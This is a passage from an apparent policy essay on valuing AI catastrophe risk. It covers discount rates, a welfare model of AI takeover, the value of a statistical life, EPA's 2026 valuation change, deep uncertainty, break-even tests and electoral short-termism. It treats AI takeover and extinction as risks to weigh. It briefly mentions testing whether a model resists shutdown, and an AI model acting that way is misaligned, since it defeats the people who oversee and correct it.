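Short timelines can make a policy more urgent without bringing its benefits closer, because a takeover could come early and the deaths much later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the arrival of a capability, the point of no return (after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome), and the time when everyone is dead. Suppose the point of no return came in 2028 and the deaths in 2060. A government would have to act before 2028, but a death prevented in 2060 would count for 51% of its value at a 2% discount rate and only 10% at 7%.

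The discount rate also matters if AI systems keep people alive but rule them badly. If people valued their self-government at $1 trillion a year, losing it forever, starting now, would have a present value of $50 trillion at a 2% rate and about $14 trillion at 7%. If the loss began in fifty years, the figures would be about $19 trillion and $485 billion, an almost fortyfold difference.

Long-lived safety institutions raise a similar difficulty. An inspectorate might cost $1 billion to set up, need ten years to become competent, and then prevent $100 million of expected harm every year, net of running costs. It would easily pass a cost-benefit test at a 2% discount rate, which values its benefits at $4.1 billion today, but fail at 7%, which values them at $726 million.

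Discounting counts most heavily against refuges, whose benefits lie mostly in the far future. If survivors needed a century to rebuild and their new civilisation then lasted indefinitely, it would be worth about seven years of the present one at a 2% discount rate and about six days at 7%.

The discount rate matters much less when costs and benefits arrive at about the same time. A testing programme that spends $50 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm in the same year passes a cost-benefit test at any discount rate.

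### How much extinction risk is worth taking for growth

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The planner chooses between two worlds. In one, AI never takes over the important decisions and creates no extinction risk, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows by between 5% and 40% a year, but humanity may die out. Growiec and Prettner tie explosive growth to a takeover because they think slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If people could have most of the growth and stay in charge, the planner would have much less reason to accept the risk.

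They calculate the chance of doom from four probabilities: that AI able to do every economically valuable task arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, that the AI later fails to correct its goals as conditions change (p₄). The total is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If each probability is 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%. The last term allows for extinction long after the takeover, whereas earlier work by the economist Charles Jones treated extinction as a one-off risk.

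The planner values a year in which people consume an amount C at (C^(1−μ) − 1)/(1 − μ), where C is 1 at subsistence and μ is the curvature of utility. Extinction reduces the value of every later year to zero. The planner discounts welfare at 0.2% to 5% a year. A discount rate on welfare reduces the weight of the future more than the same rate on money would. Under the Ramsey rule, 3% a year on welfare corresponds to about 5.6% on money in the world without a takeover.

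With a μ of 1.5 and growth of 30% after a takeover, the planner would accept the following:

| Discount rate on welfare | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable chance of extinction after 50 years | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.35% | 613 years |
| 3% | 0.28% | 1.2% | 196 years |
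| 5% | 0.28% | 3.3% | 118 years |

The figures for extinction after 50 years also allow for a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner use the 3% row as their baseline. Raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% makes the planner about 3.5 times as tolerant of immediate extinction, but about 40 times as tolerant of extinction fifty years later. At 3%, a welfare loss fifty years away counts 22% as much as the same loss today, which explains nearly all of the difference between 0.28% and 1.2% in that row. If the yearly risk instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the baseline planner never accepts the takeover.

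When the risk is immediate extinction, the curvature of utility (μ) matters far more than the discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk is 45% if μ is 1 and about 0.001% if μ is 2. When μ is 1.5, a year of life can never be worth more than 2 units, however rich people become. In the model, people today already enjoy more than 99% of that maximum, so they would be risking their lives for almost no gain.

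This makes the 0.28% figure sensitive to assumptions. Growiec and Prettner's results match a starting point at which people consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which looks like a yearly income in dollars with subsistence set at one dollar. If people consumed 47 times the subsistence level, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 9% for immediate extinction and 40% for extinction after fifty years. The acceptable risk is still much higher for the later date, but 0.28% is not a reliable safety standard.

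Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to make the AI world safe if nobody could stop AI development. They report results for a μ of 1, because at higher values the planner would refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption. At a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner would give up these shares of consumption every year, for ever:

- 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years, which for the United States in 2023 would have been $17.3 trillion, or 64% of GDP;
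- 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction;
- 93.9% to avoid that risk and a further 10% chance of extinction fifty years later;
- 25% to avoid the same pair of risks at 1% each.

Here too, the discount rate matters mainly when the disaster is distant. Raising it to 5% cuts the payment to avoid extinction in 100 years from 92% to 27%, but it cuts the payment to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction only from 87.5% to 81%.

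Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, since current spending is close to zero as a share of global consumption. They are probably right that spending should rise, but their percentages are a poor guide to a budget. The planner in their model gives up consumption in an economy that grows by 30% a year, so people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would regain their original level in about seven years. The planner is also buying complete safety. The model doesn't estimate how much risk a given sum spent on research would remove, and a budget office would need that estimate before approving the money.

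## What the value of a statistical life measures

To compare the cost of an AI safety rule with the deaths it might prevent, an agency needs to put a monetary value on preventing those deaths. American agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death.

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, an FAQ page from the Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the payment divided by the reduction in risk, so here it is $100 ÷ 0.00001, or $10 million.

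No one in this example has offered to pay $10 million. EPA stresses that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. In 2010 it proposed a less misleading unit, the value of a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death, which would express the $10 million as $10 per person. Its 2024 guidelines still use the term VSL.

### Wages, surveys and official figures

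Most of the evidence behind American figures comes from wages. Suppose two jobs need similar skills, but one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year. Workers who take the riskier job accept $1,000 for the added risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Economists make this comparison across thousands of workers and try to adjust for other differences between jobs. They also study what people pay for smoke detectors and safer cars, and survey people about what they would pay for a lower risk.

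Each method has weaknesses. Wage studies assume that workers know the risks and could get a safer job, and people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than others do. Surveys can cover any risk, including those from AI, but respondents don't have to pay what they say they would.

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists 26 estimates of the value of a statistical life, ranging from $1.3 million to $30 million in 2022 dollars. Of these, 21 come from wages and five from surveys. EPA's default figure, $10.7 million, is the mean of a distribution fitted to them. Economists published all 26 between 1974 and 1991, and EPA concedes that they may reflect outdated attitudes to risk.

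Other departments use higher figures. The Department of Transportation (DOT) updates its guidance for inflation and income. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central figure as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. DOT's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, so preventing a death on the road counted for 17% more than preventing one through cleaner air.

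The OECD notes that governments that cannot run their own studies commonly borrow existing estimates. British transport officials value preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, a figure that goes back to a small survey from the late 1990s. The European Commission's 2019 handbook on the external costs of transport uses about €3.6 million. The US value is about five times the British one. Americans are richer than Britons, but not five times richer, so much of the gap must come from the choice of method. An AI safety measure that just breaks even under the US value might have to prevent about five times as many deaths to break even under the British one.

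### Large risks and limited wealth

EPA's rules typically cut each person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Many estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. If a person would pay $140 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, the VSL implies they would pay $140,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk and $1.4 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk. The median American household had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022. Nobody can pay more than they own, earn and can borrow, and people become more reluctant to give up each additional dollar as they get poorer.

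A simple model shows where the VSL starts to mislead. Let w be everything a person will have to spend over a lifetime, u(w) the well-being it brings, and p the risk of death. If well-being after death is zero, the most they would pay to remove the risk is the amount x that satisfies

u(w − x) = (1 − p)u(w)

Suppose w is $2 million, including future earnings, and the curvature of utility (μ) is 2. A VSL of $14 million for tiny risks then implies that life would be barely worth living on $250,000. The person would pay these amounts:

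| Risk removed | Payment implied by the VSL | Payment in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $140 | $140 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,000 | $13,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $140,000 | $131,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.4 million | $824,000 |
| Certain death | $14 million | $1.75 million |

The exact amounts depend on the assumptions, but the payment can never exceed w. In this example, the VSL works well for policies that cut the risk by up to about one percentage point, but badly for a policy that would eliminate a 10% risk. Many people would reach their limit sooner because they can't borrow against future earnings.

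A high background risk has the opposite effect. If someone has a 10% chance of dying and a policy would reduce it only slightly, they should pay about 11% more than usual for each unit of reduction, because they are less likely to be alive to spend the money. People might normally still want to save the money for their heirs, but extinction would leave no heirs.

Valued at the transport department's figure, the lives of all 340 million Americans add up to about $4,800 trillion, some 27 times the country's household wealth in mid-2025. Americans could never pay that sum. It makes sense only when multiplied by a small change in risk, as it is in estimates of how much spending on AI safety is worthwhile.

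### When everyone dies, or nobody does

Because analysts add up individual risks, they give the same value to many separate deaths and to one shared disaster with the same expected toll. About 39,000 Americans die on the roads each year. With a single VSL, that toll counts the same as a roughly 1-in-8,700 chance each year that every American dies at once. Most people would probably find the second much worse, even if they thought only about people now alive. A woman who accepts $142 for a 1-in-100,000 risk to herself would presumably want far more if her children faced the same risk. EPA acknowledges that people often pay more to reduce a risk that others share, but wage studies mostly measure what workers want for risks to themselves.

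The sum also adds nothing for human extinction itself, so killing everyone counts as only about 1% worse than killing 99%. On the present-lives argument, that is about right, because the last 3.4 million Americans matter as much as any other 3.4 million. Derek Parfit thought the difference between a war that killed 99% of humanity and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that killed 99%. That greater difference comes mainly from people who would never exist, whom the VSL leaves out.

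An AI takeover that leaves everyone alive also counts as no loss under the VSL, though agencies can value some non-fatal harms another way. The health department values a year in full health, called a quality-adjusted life year, at $726,000 using a 3% discount rate. If officials extended that method to political freedom and decided that life under AI rule was a tenth worse, the loss to 340 million Americans would be about $25 trillion a year. But the method uses health scores, and no survey supports the figure of a tenth. An agency would need new research on what people would pay to keep governing themselves.

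### Age and years of life

The VSL gives the same value to preventing the death of an 80-year-old and of a 10-year-old. Some economists prefer to count the years of life each would lose.

Kearsley explains how the health department values a year of life. A typical 40-year-old has 40.7 years left, which discounting at 3% reduces to 23.1. Dividing the $14.1 million value of a statistical life by 23.1 gives $611,000 a year. Discounting at 7% leaves 13.7 years, each worth $1,030,000, so a higher discount rate does not lower the value of preventing a 40-year-old's death today. With the 3% rate and $611,000 a year, preventing the death of an 80-year-old with nine years left would be worth just under $5 million, and that of a ten-year-old with seventy years left about $18 million.

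EPA does not recommend this method because it assumes that every year of life is worth the same, and the evidence on age is mixed. Several wage studies find that the VSL peaks in middle age, while others find that it rises with age or find no clear pattern. Some surveys find that people over 70 would pay less than younger adults, but others do not.

Politics has also discouraged agencies from using different values for different ages. In 2003 EPA applied a lower value to people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, and the outcry over this "senior discount" deterred agencies from trying it again. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value for children, to $26 million, but it withdrew the policy in February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Commission objected that the evidence came from a handful of surveys, including ones of parents in Milan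 and Orlando, and that the value assigned to a person would halve on their 18th birthday. It also worried about appearing to inflate benefits to justify regulations it already wanted.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age but suggests that they also show results in life-years. The choice between VSL and life-years matters for a pandemic that mostly kills old people, but much less for extinction, because the average American is about 40, the age at which the two methods agree.

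### Whether dread deserves a premium

People may fear some deaths more than others. EPA lists eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, catastrophic, man-made, new or controllable. Nearly all of them would make a death caused by an AI takeover more frightening. Most VSL estimates, however, are based on workplace accidents, which are more familiar and come with jobs that people chose.

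There is a fair case for a premium, because cost-benefit analysis is supposed to reflect what people want. If people would pay twice as much to avoid one kind of death, an agency that ignores this is replacing their preferences with its own. EPA made a similar argument for cancer, which often involves dread and a long illness, and at one point thought it had enough evidence to add a premium.

However, people may dread a risk because they overestimate its probability. An analyst who uses the correct probability and then adds a premium for dread would partly reintroduce that mistake. A premium also means saving fewer lives. If an agency counted dreaded deaths double, it would choose to prevent six of them instead of ten ordinary ones.

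EPA finds no consensus on the size or even the direction of these effects. Its scientific advisers supported adjusting the main estimate only for rising incomes and the timing of the risk, and said any other adjustment belonged in a separate sensitivity analysis. That seems right for AI too, since a premium that doubled the VSL would matter much less than the 26-fold gap between the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and Toby Ord's.

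### EPA stops pricing the benefits of cleaner air

Officials have some freedom to choose a VSL, or to leave it out. From 2004 to 2008, EPA's air office used $6.6 million while the agency's official default was $7.4 million, both in 2006 dollars. The office never put the lower figure through scientific peer review, and EPA later returned to the default.

In January 2026 EPA went much further, announcing in a routine rule on emissions from new combustion turbines that it would stop putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. EPA (2026) argued in the rule's economic analysis that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It cited uncertainty about how many deaths the pollution causes, especially at low concentrations, and about how to value them. It particularly criticized a shortcut that assigns a national average benefit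 to each ton of pollution avoided, although the harm depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. EPA said it would keep estimating emissions in tons but would not return to dollar values until it was confident enough in its models, and it promised to seek peer review of any new methods.

The analysis for the 2024 proposal estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The analysis for the final rule describes the health effects only in words, but estimates a net saving for industry of $33.8 million to $87.0 million over eight years at a 3% discount rate.

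EPA stopped using the VSL for two pollutants and said it might start again. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) said that EPA had replaced a value of about $11.7 million per life with zero. EPA did not set the VSL to zero, but leaving a benefit out of a comparison of dollar costs with dollar benefits has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reject EPA's reasoning point by point. Both work at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. They make four main objections:

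- EPA had reported uncertainty for decades, using ranges and sensitivity analyses that outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed.
- The evidence that fine particles cause early deaths is strong, and it supports counting benefits even where the air already meets national standards.
- Economists have estimated the VSL in hundreds of studies. A 2025 OECD review compared 277 of them, covering 49 countries.
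- Costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still put them in dollars and spent only six lines on their uncertainty.

The last objection is the hardest for EPA to answer. The agency's concern about average benefits per ton is reasonable, and its own VSL estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, but these are reasons to publish a wide range. EPA also did not hold its cost estimates to the same standard.

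The change has less legal effect than the headlines suggested. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that Congress told EPA to set most air pollution standards without weighing costs against the dollar value of better health. The turbine limits depend on what the best available technology can achieve. EPA produces the dollar figures to comply with presidential orders, and they matter more for White House review and public argument than for setting the standards. In 2024, for example, EPA promoted a stricter limit on fine particles by saying each dollar spent could bring as much as $77 in health benefits.

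The health and transport departments did not follow EPA's example. Two months after the turbine rule, both published updated VSLs of about $14 million.

EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February and most of those for power plants in September. EPA (2026) put savings of more than $300 billion in the headline of its power plant announcement. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the repeals will lose about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air. It also projects 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 from these repeals and a further proposed rollback of vehicle pollution limits. It values the health benefits lost from the power plant repeal alone at more than double EPA's estimate of the savings.

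EPA refused to put a dollar value on these deaths despite decades of data on the health effects of fine particles. An agency that did not want to regulate AI could give the same reason for leaving catastrophe out of its figures, and more convincingly, because nobody has frequency data for estimating the chance that advanced AI kills everyone.

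## How cost-benefit analysis handles risks with no track record

The benefit of a safety rule is the loss it might prevent, multiplied by how much it lowers the chance of that loss. Road safety officials can estimate the change in probability from decades of crash records. Officials regulating AI have no comparable record of extinctions, and without a probability estimate they cannot calculate the benefit. The analysis can therefore stall before anyone has to choose a discount rate or decide whether to count benefits to people born in 2150.

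As OMB notes, Executive Order 12866 recognises that "some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify", but agencies must still decide whether a rule is worth its cost.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about uncertain matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. Later writers call this Knightian, radical or deep uncertainty. *The radical uncertainties of coronavirus* (Prospect, 2020), by the economist John Kay and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King, applies the idea to pandemics and to robots that escape human control.

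Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls uncertainty "bounded" when officials know only that the chance of a disaster is within some range, such as 1% to 5%. Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation but doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI does horrific harm within fifty years. Published estimates of the chance of AI doom range from below 0.01% to above 95%, so they hardly narrow the possibilities.

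*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI risks are harder to assess than drug risks because analysts cannot even list all the harms whose probabilities they want to estimate. Drug regulators, by contrast, know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often a new drug causes it.

### Whether officials can avoid probabilities

Phillips-Robins argues that deep uncertainty makes no sense as a concept for policymakers, because they have to act. The argument draws on Milton Friedman, who held that economists may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Commuters may say nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train, and presumably wouldn't if they thought an attack at all likely.

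Phillips-Robins also uses the "Dutch book" argument that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept sets of bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose a man thinks an AI disaster has a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. He would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens and $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. He would spend $120 and collect $100 whether or not the disaster happens.

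In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay replies that the man can refuse to bet. "Rational people do not bet on most things," Kay writes, and the sensible answer to many questions is "I don't know". He adds that a collection of guesses about the same thing is not a probability distribution. Kay and King want governments to look for plans that work in many possible futures, have spare capacity, and can lose a part without the whole system failing.

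Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker can't avoid betting, because doing nothing is also a bet. That seems right. Kay and King's advice doesn't avoid the difficulty either, since spare capacity costs money and a government has to decide which disasters to build it for. Resilience is also of little use against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

But an observer can learn less about probability from a choice than Friedman's argument suggests. Sunstein points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, though the dogs may have no idea of the real odds. If an official rejects a $1 billion safety rule, an observer can infer at most that she acted as if its benefits were worth less than $1 billion. Many probabilities fit that decision, because she needed to judge only whether the probability was above or below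 a threshold.

### Break-even analysis

An analyst can work out where that line is. In break-even analysis, the analyst starts from a policy's cost and calculates how large a risk reduction would justify it:

required cut in risk = cost ÷ loss if the disaster happens

Suppose an AI safety rule costs Americans $1 billion a year, or about $3 each. At a round value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the deaths of all of the roughly 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by at least $1 billion divided by $3,300 trillion, or about 1 in 3.3 million. A reduction of that size would prevent about 100 expected deaths a year.

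Whether the rule is likely to reach the threshold still depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of extinction is 10% over a century, or roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, the rule has to remove only 0.03% of the risk. If the chance is 0.01% over a century, or 1 in a million a year, it has to remove about 30%, which is a lot to expect of one rule.

Break-even analysis settles some cases. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. An agency should adopt the rule without knowing where in that range the benefits fall, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The method fails when the benefits could range from nothing to enormous and the agency knows nothing about the probabilities.

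American agencies often use the method. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, notes that the 2003 Circular A-4 recommends it under the name "threshold analysis", but only as one aid to judgement. An agency could therefore publish the 1-in-3.3-million figure for an AI rule today without estimating the probability of extinction or counting anyone not yet born.

### When almost any rule passes

An obvious objection is that the test is too easy to pass. A rule that costs $1 million a year passes if it cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 3.3 billion, and nobody could prove that a pointless reporting form doesn't cut it by that much. The future-generations argument makes the test far easier to pass. If an agency valued 100 trillion future people at $10 million each, a $1 billion rule would need to cut the risk by only one in a trillion.

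When tiny chances of enormous outcomes determine a decision, philosophers call the problem fanaticism. Phillips-Robins cites an example from the judge Richard Posner. Some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could crush the Earth into a dense sphere. Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, a ban costing $1 billion would break even if it prevented a 1-in-600,000 chance of disaster, so regulators might have had to stop the research based only on that suggestion.

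Fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain but modest one, is hard to reject without rejecting something reasonable. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They would probably accept another small drop in probability for a vastly larger number of lives. After enough of these trades, they would be choosing a minute chance of an astronomical benefit over the certainty of saving one life.

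An agency can ask for evidence that the rule works. Phillips-Robins suggests that analysts start from what similar policies have achieved and give a speculative estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. On some plausible models, the expected benefit then falls as the claimed benefit rises. A claim that a programme will save ten lives may be true, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. This scepticism can go too far, because the record of pollution clean-ups is a poor guide to a technology that might kill billions. But an agency can reasonably insist that a rule have a mechanism for reducing the risk, such as making developers test whether a model resists shutdown and fix it if it does, rather than just fill in a pointless form.

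The agency should also compare the rule with its alternatives. Farber complains that break-even analysis encourages officials to consider only whether to adopt a proposal as it stands. When the Justice Department's prison rape standards easily passed the break-even test, several commentators asked for stricter ones, and the department refused for reasons Farber finds dubious. An agency can avoid this by testing each addition separately. If a stricter AI rule would cost $3 billion a year instead of $1 billion, the extra $2 billion should reduce the risk by at least a further 1 in 1.65 million.

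The calculation should also include the risks a rule creates. If the $1 billion rule also delayed medical advances that would have prevented 100 American deaths a year, its full cost would be $2 billion, and the required cut in risk would double. If it moved AI development to less careful companies, it might increase the chance of extinction, in which case it would fail the cost-benefit test however little it cost.

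These checks deal with most of the objection, but they bring back some of the judgement about probabilities that break-even analysis was meant to avoid. Farber doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can reliably set its upper and lower limits. Officials may also overlook a small chance of a large benefit. Suppose a rule has a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of cutting the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The rule will probably fall short of the break-even point, but its expected effect is a cut of 1 in 200,000, more than 16 times the cut needed to break even.

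Farber suggests surveying a wide range of outside experts, partly to counter groupthink within an agency. Farber also suggests weighing the best and worst plausible cases directly. If one theory implies that a rule costing $1 billion would prevent $33 billion of expected harm and another implies no harm to prevent, an agency would adopt the rule if it gave the worse case more than about 3% of the weight. That weight reflects how cautious the agency wants to be, so a minister could defend it openly as a political choice.

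### Precaution against catastrophe

Some lawyers and environmentalists prefer the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires governments to regulate a possible danger even without proof that it is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this form because every option carries some danger, so the principle forbids both regulation and inaction. Applied to AI, it would forbid both building the technology, which might destroy humanity, and banning it, which might prevent cures for terrible diseases.

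A narrower version applies only to catastrophes. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of choosing between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds. Following John Rawls, Gardiner thinks maximin makes sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they give up, and face an outcome they could hardly accept.

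In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends special precautions against worst cases, partly because people underrate very large losses and politicians delay when costs are immediate and benefits come much later. In his 2024 version, the case for a precaution depends on its cost. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is most attractive when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. A society that spent heavily on every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely.

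On this version, the case for an AI testing rule that costs each American $3 a year is strong. The case for a long ban on advanced AI is much weaker, because the ban would also give up what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) adds that when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Rules that let officials see what developers are training, and stop it if necessary, would be such an option.

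Phillips-Robins objects that no available policy rules out the worst case, so officials can't use maximin to decide which precautions to take or how much to spend. Gardiner requires that a threat be realistic, and judging that still involves probabilities. Maximin is therefore better as a reason to act without a precise estimate than as a way to set a budget.

### Fat tails and small risks

Even a well-supported probability estimate can mislead if extreme events are more common than assumed. Extremes are very rare in a thin-tailed distribution such as human height, where nobody is nine feet tall, but more common in a fat-tailed one such as changes in share prices. If monthly changes in the S&P 500 index had followed a normal distribution, the largest rise between 1871 and 2021 would have been about 16%, but it was 50.3%. Deaths from pandemics are also fat-tailed, and the worst few pandemics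 account for most of them. If AI disasters follow the same pattern, years of minor incidents would be a poor guide to the average loss, since most of it would come from events that haven't happened yet.

Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that expected loss can be infinite when risks have fat tails, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity rises. Suppose the loss of welfare roughly doubles each time a disaster halves what people can consume, as it does when the curvature of utility (μ) is 2. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, the greater severity cancels the lower probability, so every step adds about the same amount to the expected loss and the total grows without limit. Cost-benefit analysis then implies that society should give up almost all its income to avoid the danger. If each halving is only a quarter as likely as the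 last, the total is finite.

Phillips-Robins replies that the loss can't be infinite, because nothing worse than extinction can happen and people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But an analyst has to decide where to set the limit. In the example, stopping after twenty halvings gives twice the expected loss of stopping after ten. The $3,300 trillion in the break-even calculation is such a limit, and accepting the future-generations argument would raise it enormously.

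Agencies more often make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as zero, which courts have sometimes allowed. This is harmless when little is at stake. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of one death counts for $10, but the same chance of 330 million deaths counts for $3.3 billion. Officials may make this mistake without noticing. Farber explains that an agency that has approved similar projects for years without a disaster comes to think that none will happen. EPA openly did much the same with the health benefits of cleaner air.

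Livermore (2022) thinks in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that better methods would help less than a way to review agencies' decisions not to act. Livermore wants OIRA to lead a government-wide search for catastrophic risks that agencies could reduce at a reasonable cost. OIRA set a precedent under George W. Bush when it sent agencies "prompt letters", some of which urged them to deal with risks they had neglected.

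### Asking insurers to price AI disasters

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the government get some of the missing numbers by copying an exercise the Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year Treasury officials write a detailed attack scenario, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

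An AI version would estimate losses from specific disasters, such as a cyberattack on the financial system. It would also give officials a reason to think through how each disaster might unfold and what could stop it. That planning might be worth the money even if the estimates were poor.

An exercise like the Treasury's would not supply probabilities, because insurers estimate the damage on the assumption that the attack happens. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. A $100 million safety measure that prevented such a loss would be worth its cost if the yearly chance of the attack was above 1 in 2,400, but the exercise does not estimate that chance.

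For the same reason, Carpenter and colleagues are too confident that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears of AI. A far-fetched disaster with an estimated cost of $1 trillion could easily alarm people more than one with no estimate. The fuller scheme in *Dark Speculation* partly addresses this by having underwriters also estimate probabilities, independently of the people who write the scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some deep uncertainty would remain.

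CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers lack the data on the frequency and severity of AI losses that they need to set prices, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents. The database would help most with failures that happen often enough to yield such data. Asking insurers to price the risk of extinction would add almost nothing, because no insurer would survive to pay a claim and an agency can already estimate the loss from the population and the value of a statistical life.

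## How elections shorten the horizon of policy

A safety measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still fail politically, because the legislators who must vote for it may gain nothing by doing so. A politician's electoral horizon is the period, usually up to the next election, within which results can help or hurt that politician. For a member of the US House of Representatives, it is two years at most. *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik, 2015) lists the terms of national parliaments in 70 democracies. Most are four or five years, and only the US House has terms as short as two.

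A short electoral horizon is different from a high discount rate. Suppose a minister can spend £100 million on a sea wall that will prevent £1 billion of flood damage in twenty years. That benefit is worth £554 million today at a discount rate of 3% and £258 million at 7%, well above the cost in both cases. But the next election is in three years, and by then voters will have seen only the tax rise and the construction work. A minister who didn't discount the future at all might still lose votes by building the wall. Lowering the official discount rate wouldn't help her, because she already thinks the wall is worth its cost.

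### Why prevention may win few votes

MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, lists the reasons scholars give for doubting that democracies can deal with long-term problems: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful groups with short-term interests, and the powerlessness of people who do not yet exist. All of these could hinder an AI safety law.

Successful prevention leaves voters little to see. If a compulsory test keeps a developer from releasing a model that would have helped terrorists make a virus, no epidemic follows. But none would have followed if the model had been harmless either, so voters can't tell whether the test prevented anything. A minister who spends the same money on a hospital can show voters the building.

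Politicians who pass an AI law may see the credit go to their successors, since a law passed in 2027 might not prevent a disaster until 2035. The costs start at once and fall on companies that can lobby against the law. Suppose a rule costs five developers a total of $300 million a year and is worth $3 billion a year to Americans as a whole. Each developer loses an average of $60 million a year, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists, while each American gains about $9, which few people would write to a senator about.

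People who are not yet born can't vote, lobby or give money to a campaign. Foreigners can't vote either, though an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Both groups depend on how much voters care about them.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on prevention comes from natural disasters in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied more than 3,000 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated separately how government relief after disasters and spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, affected the vote for the president's party. Their estimates allowed for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election.

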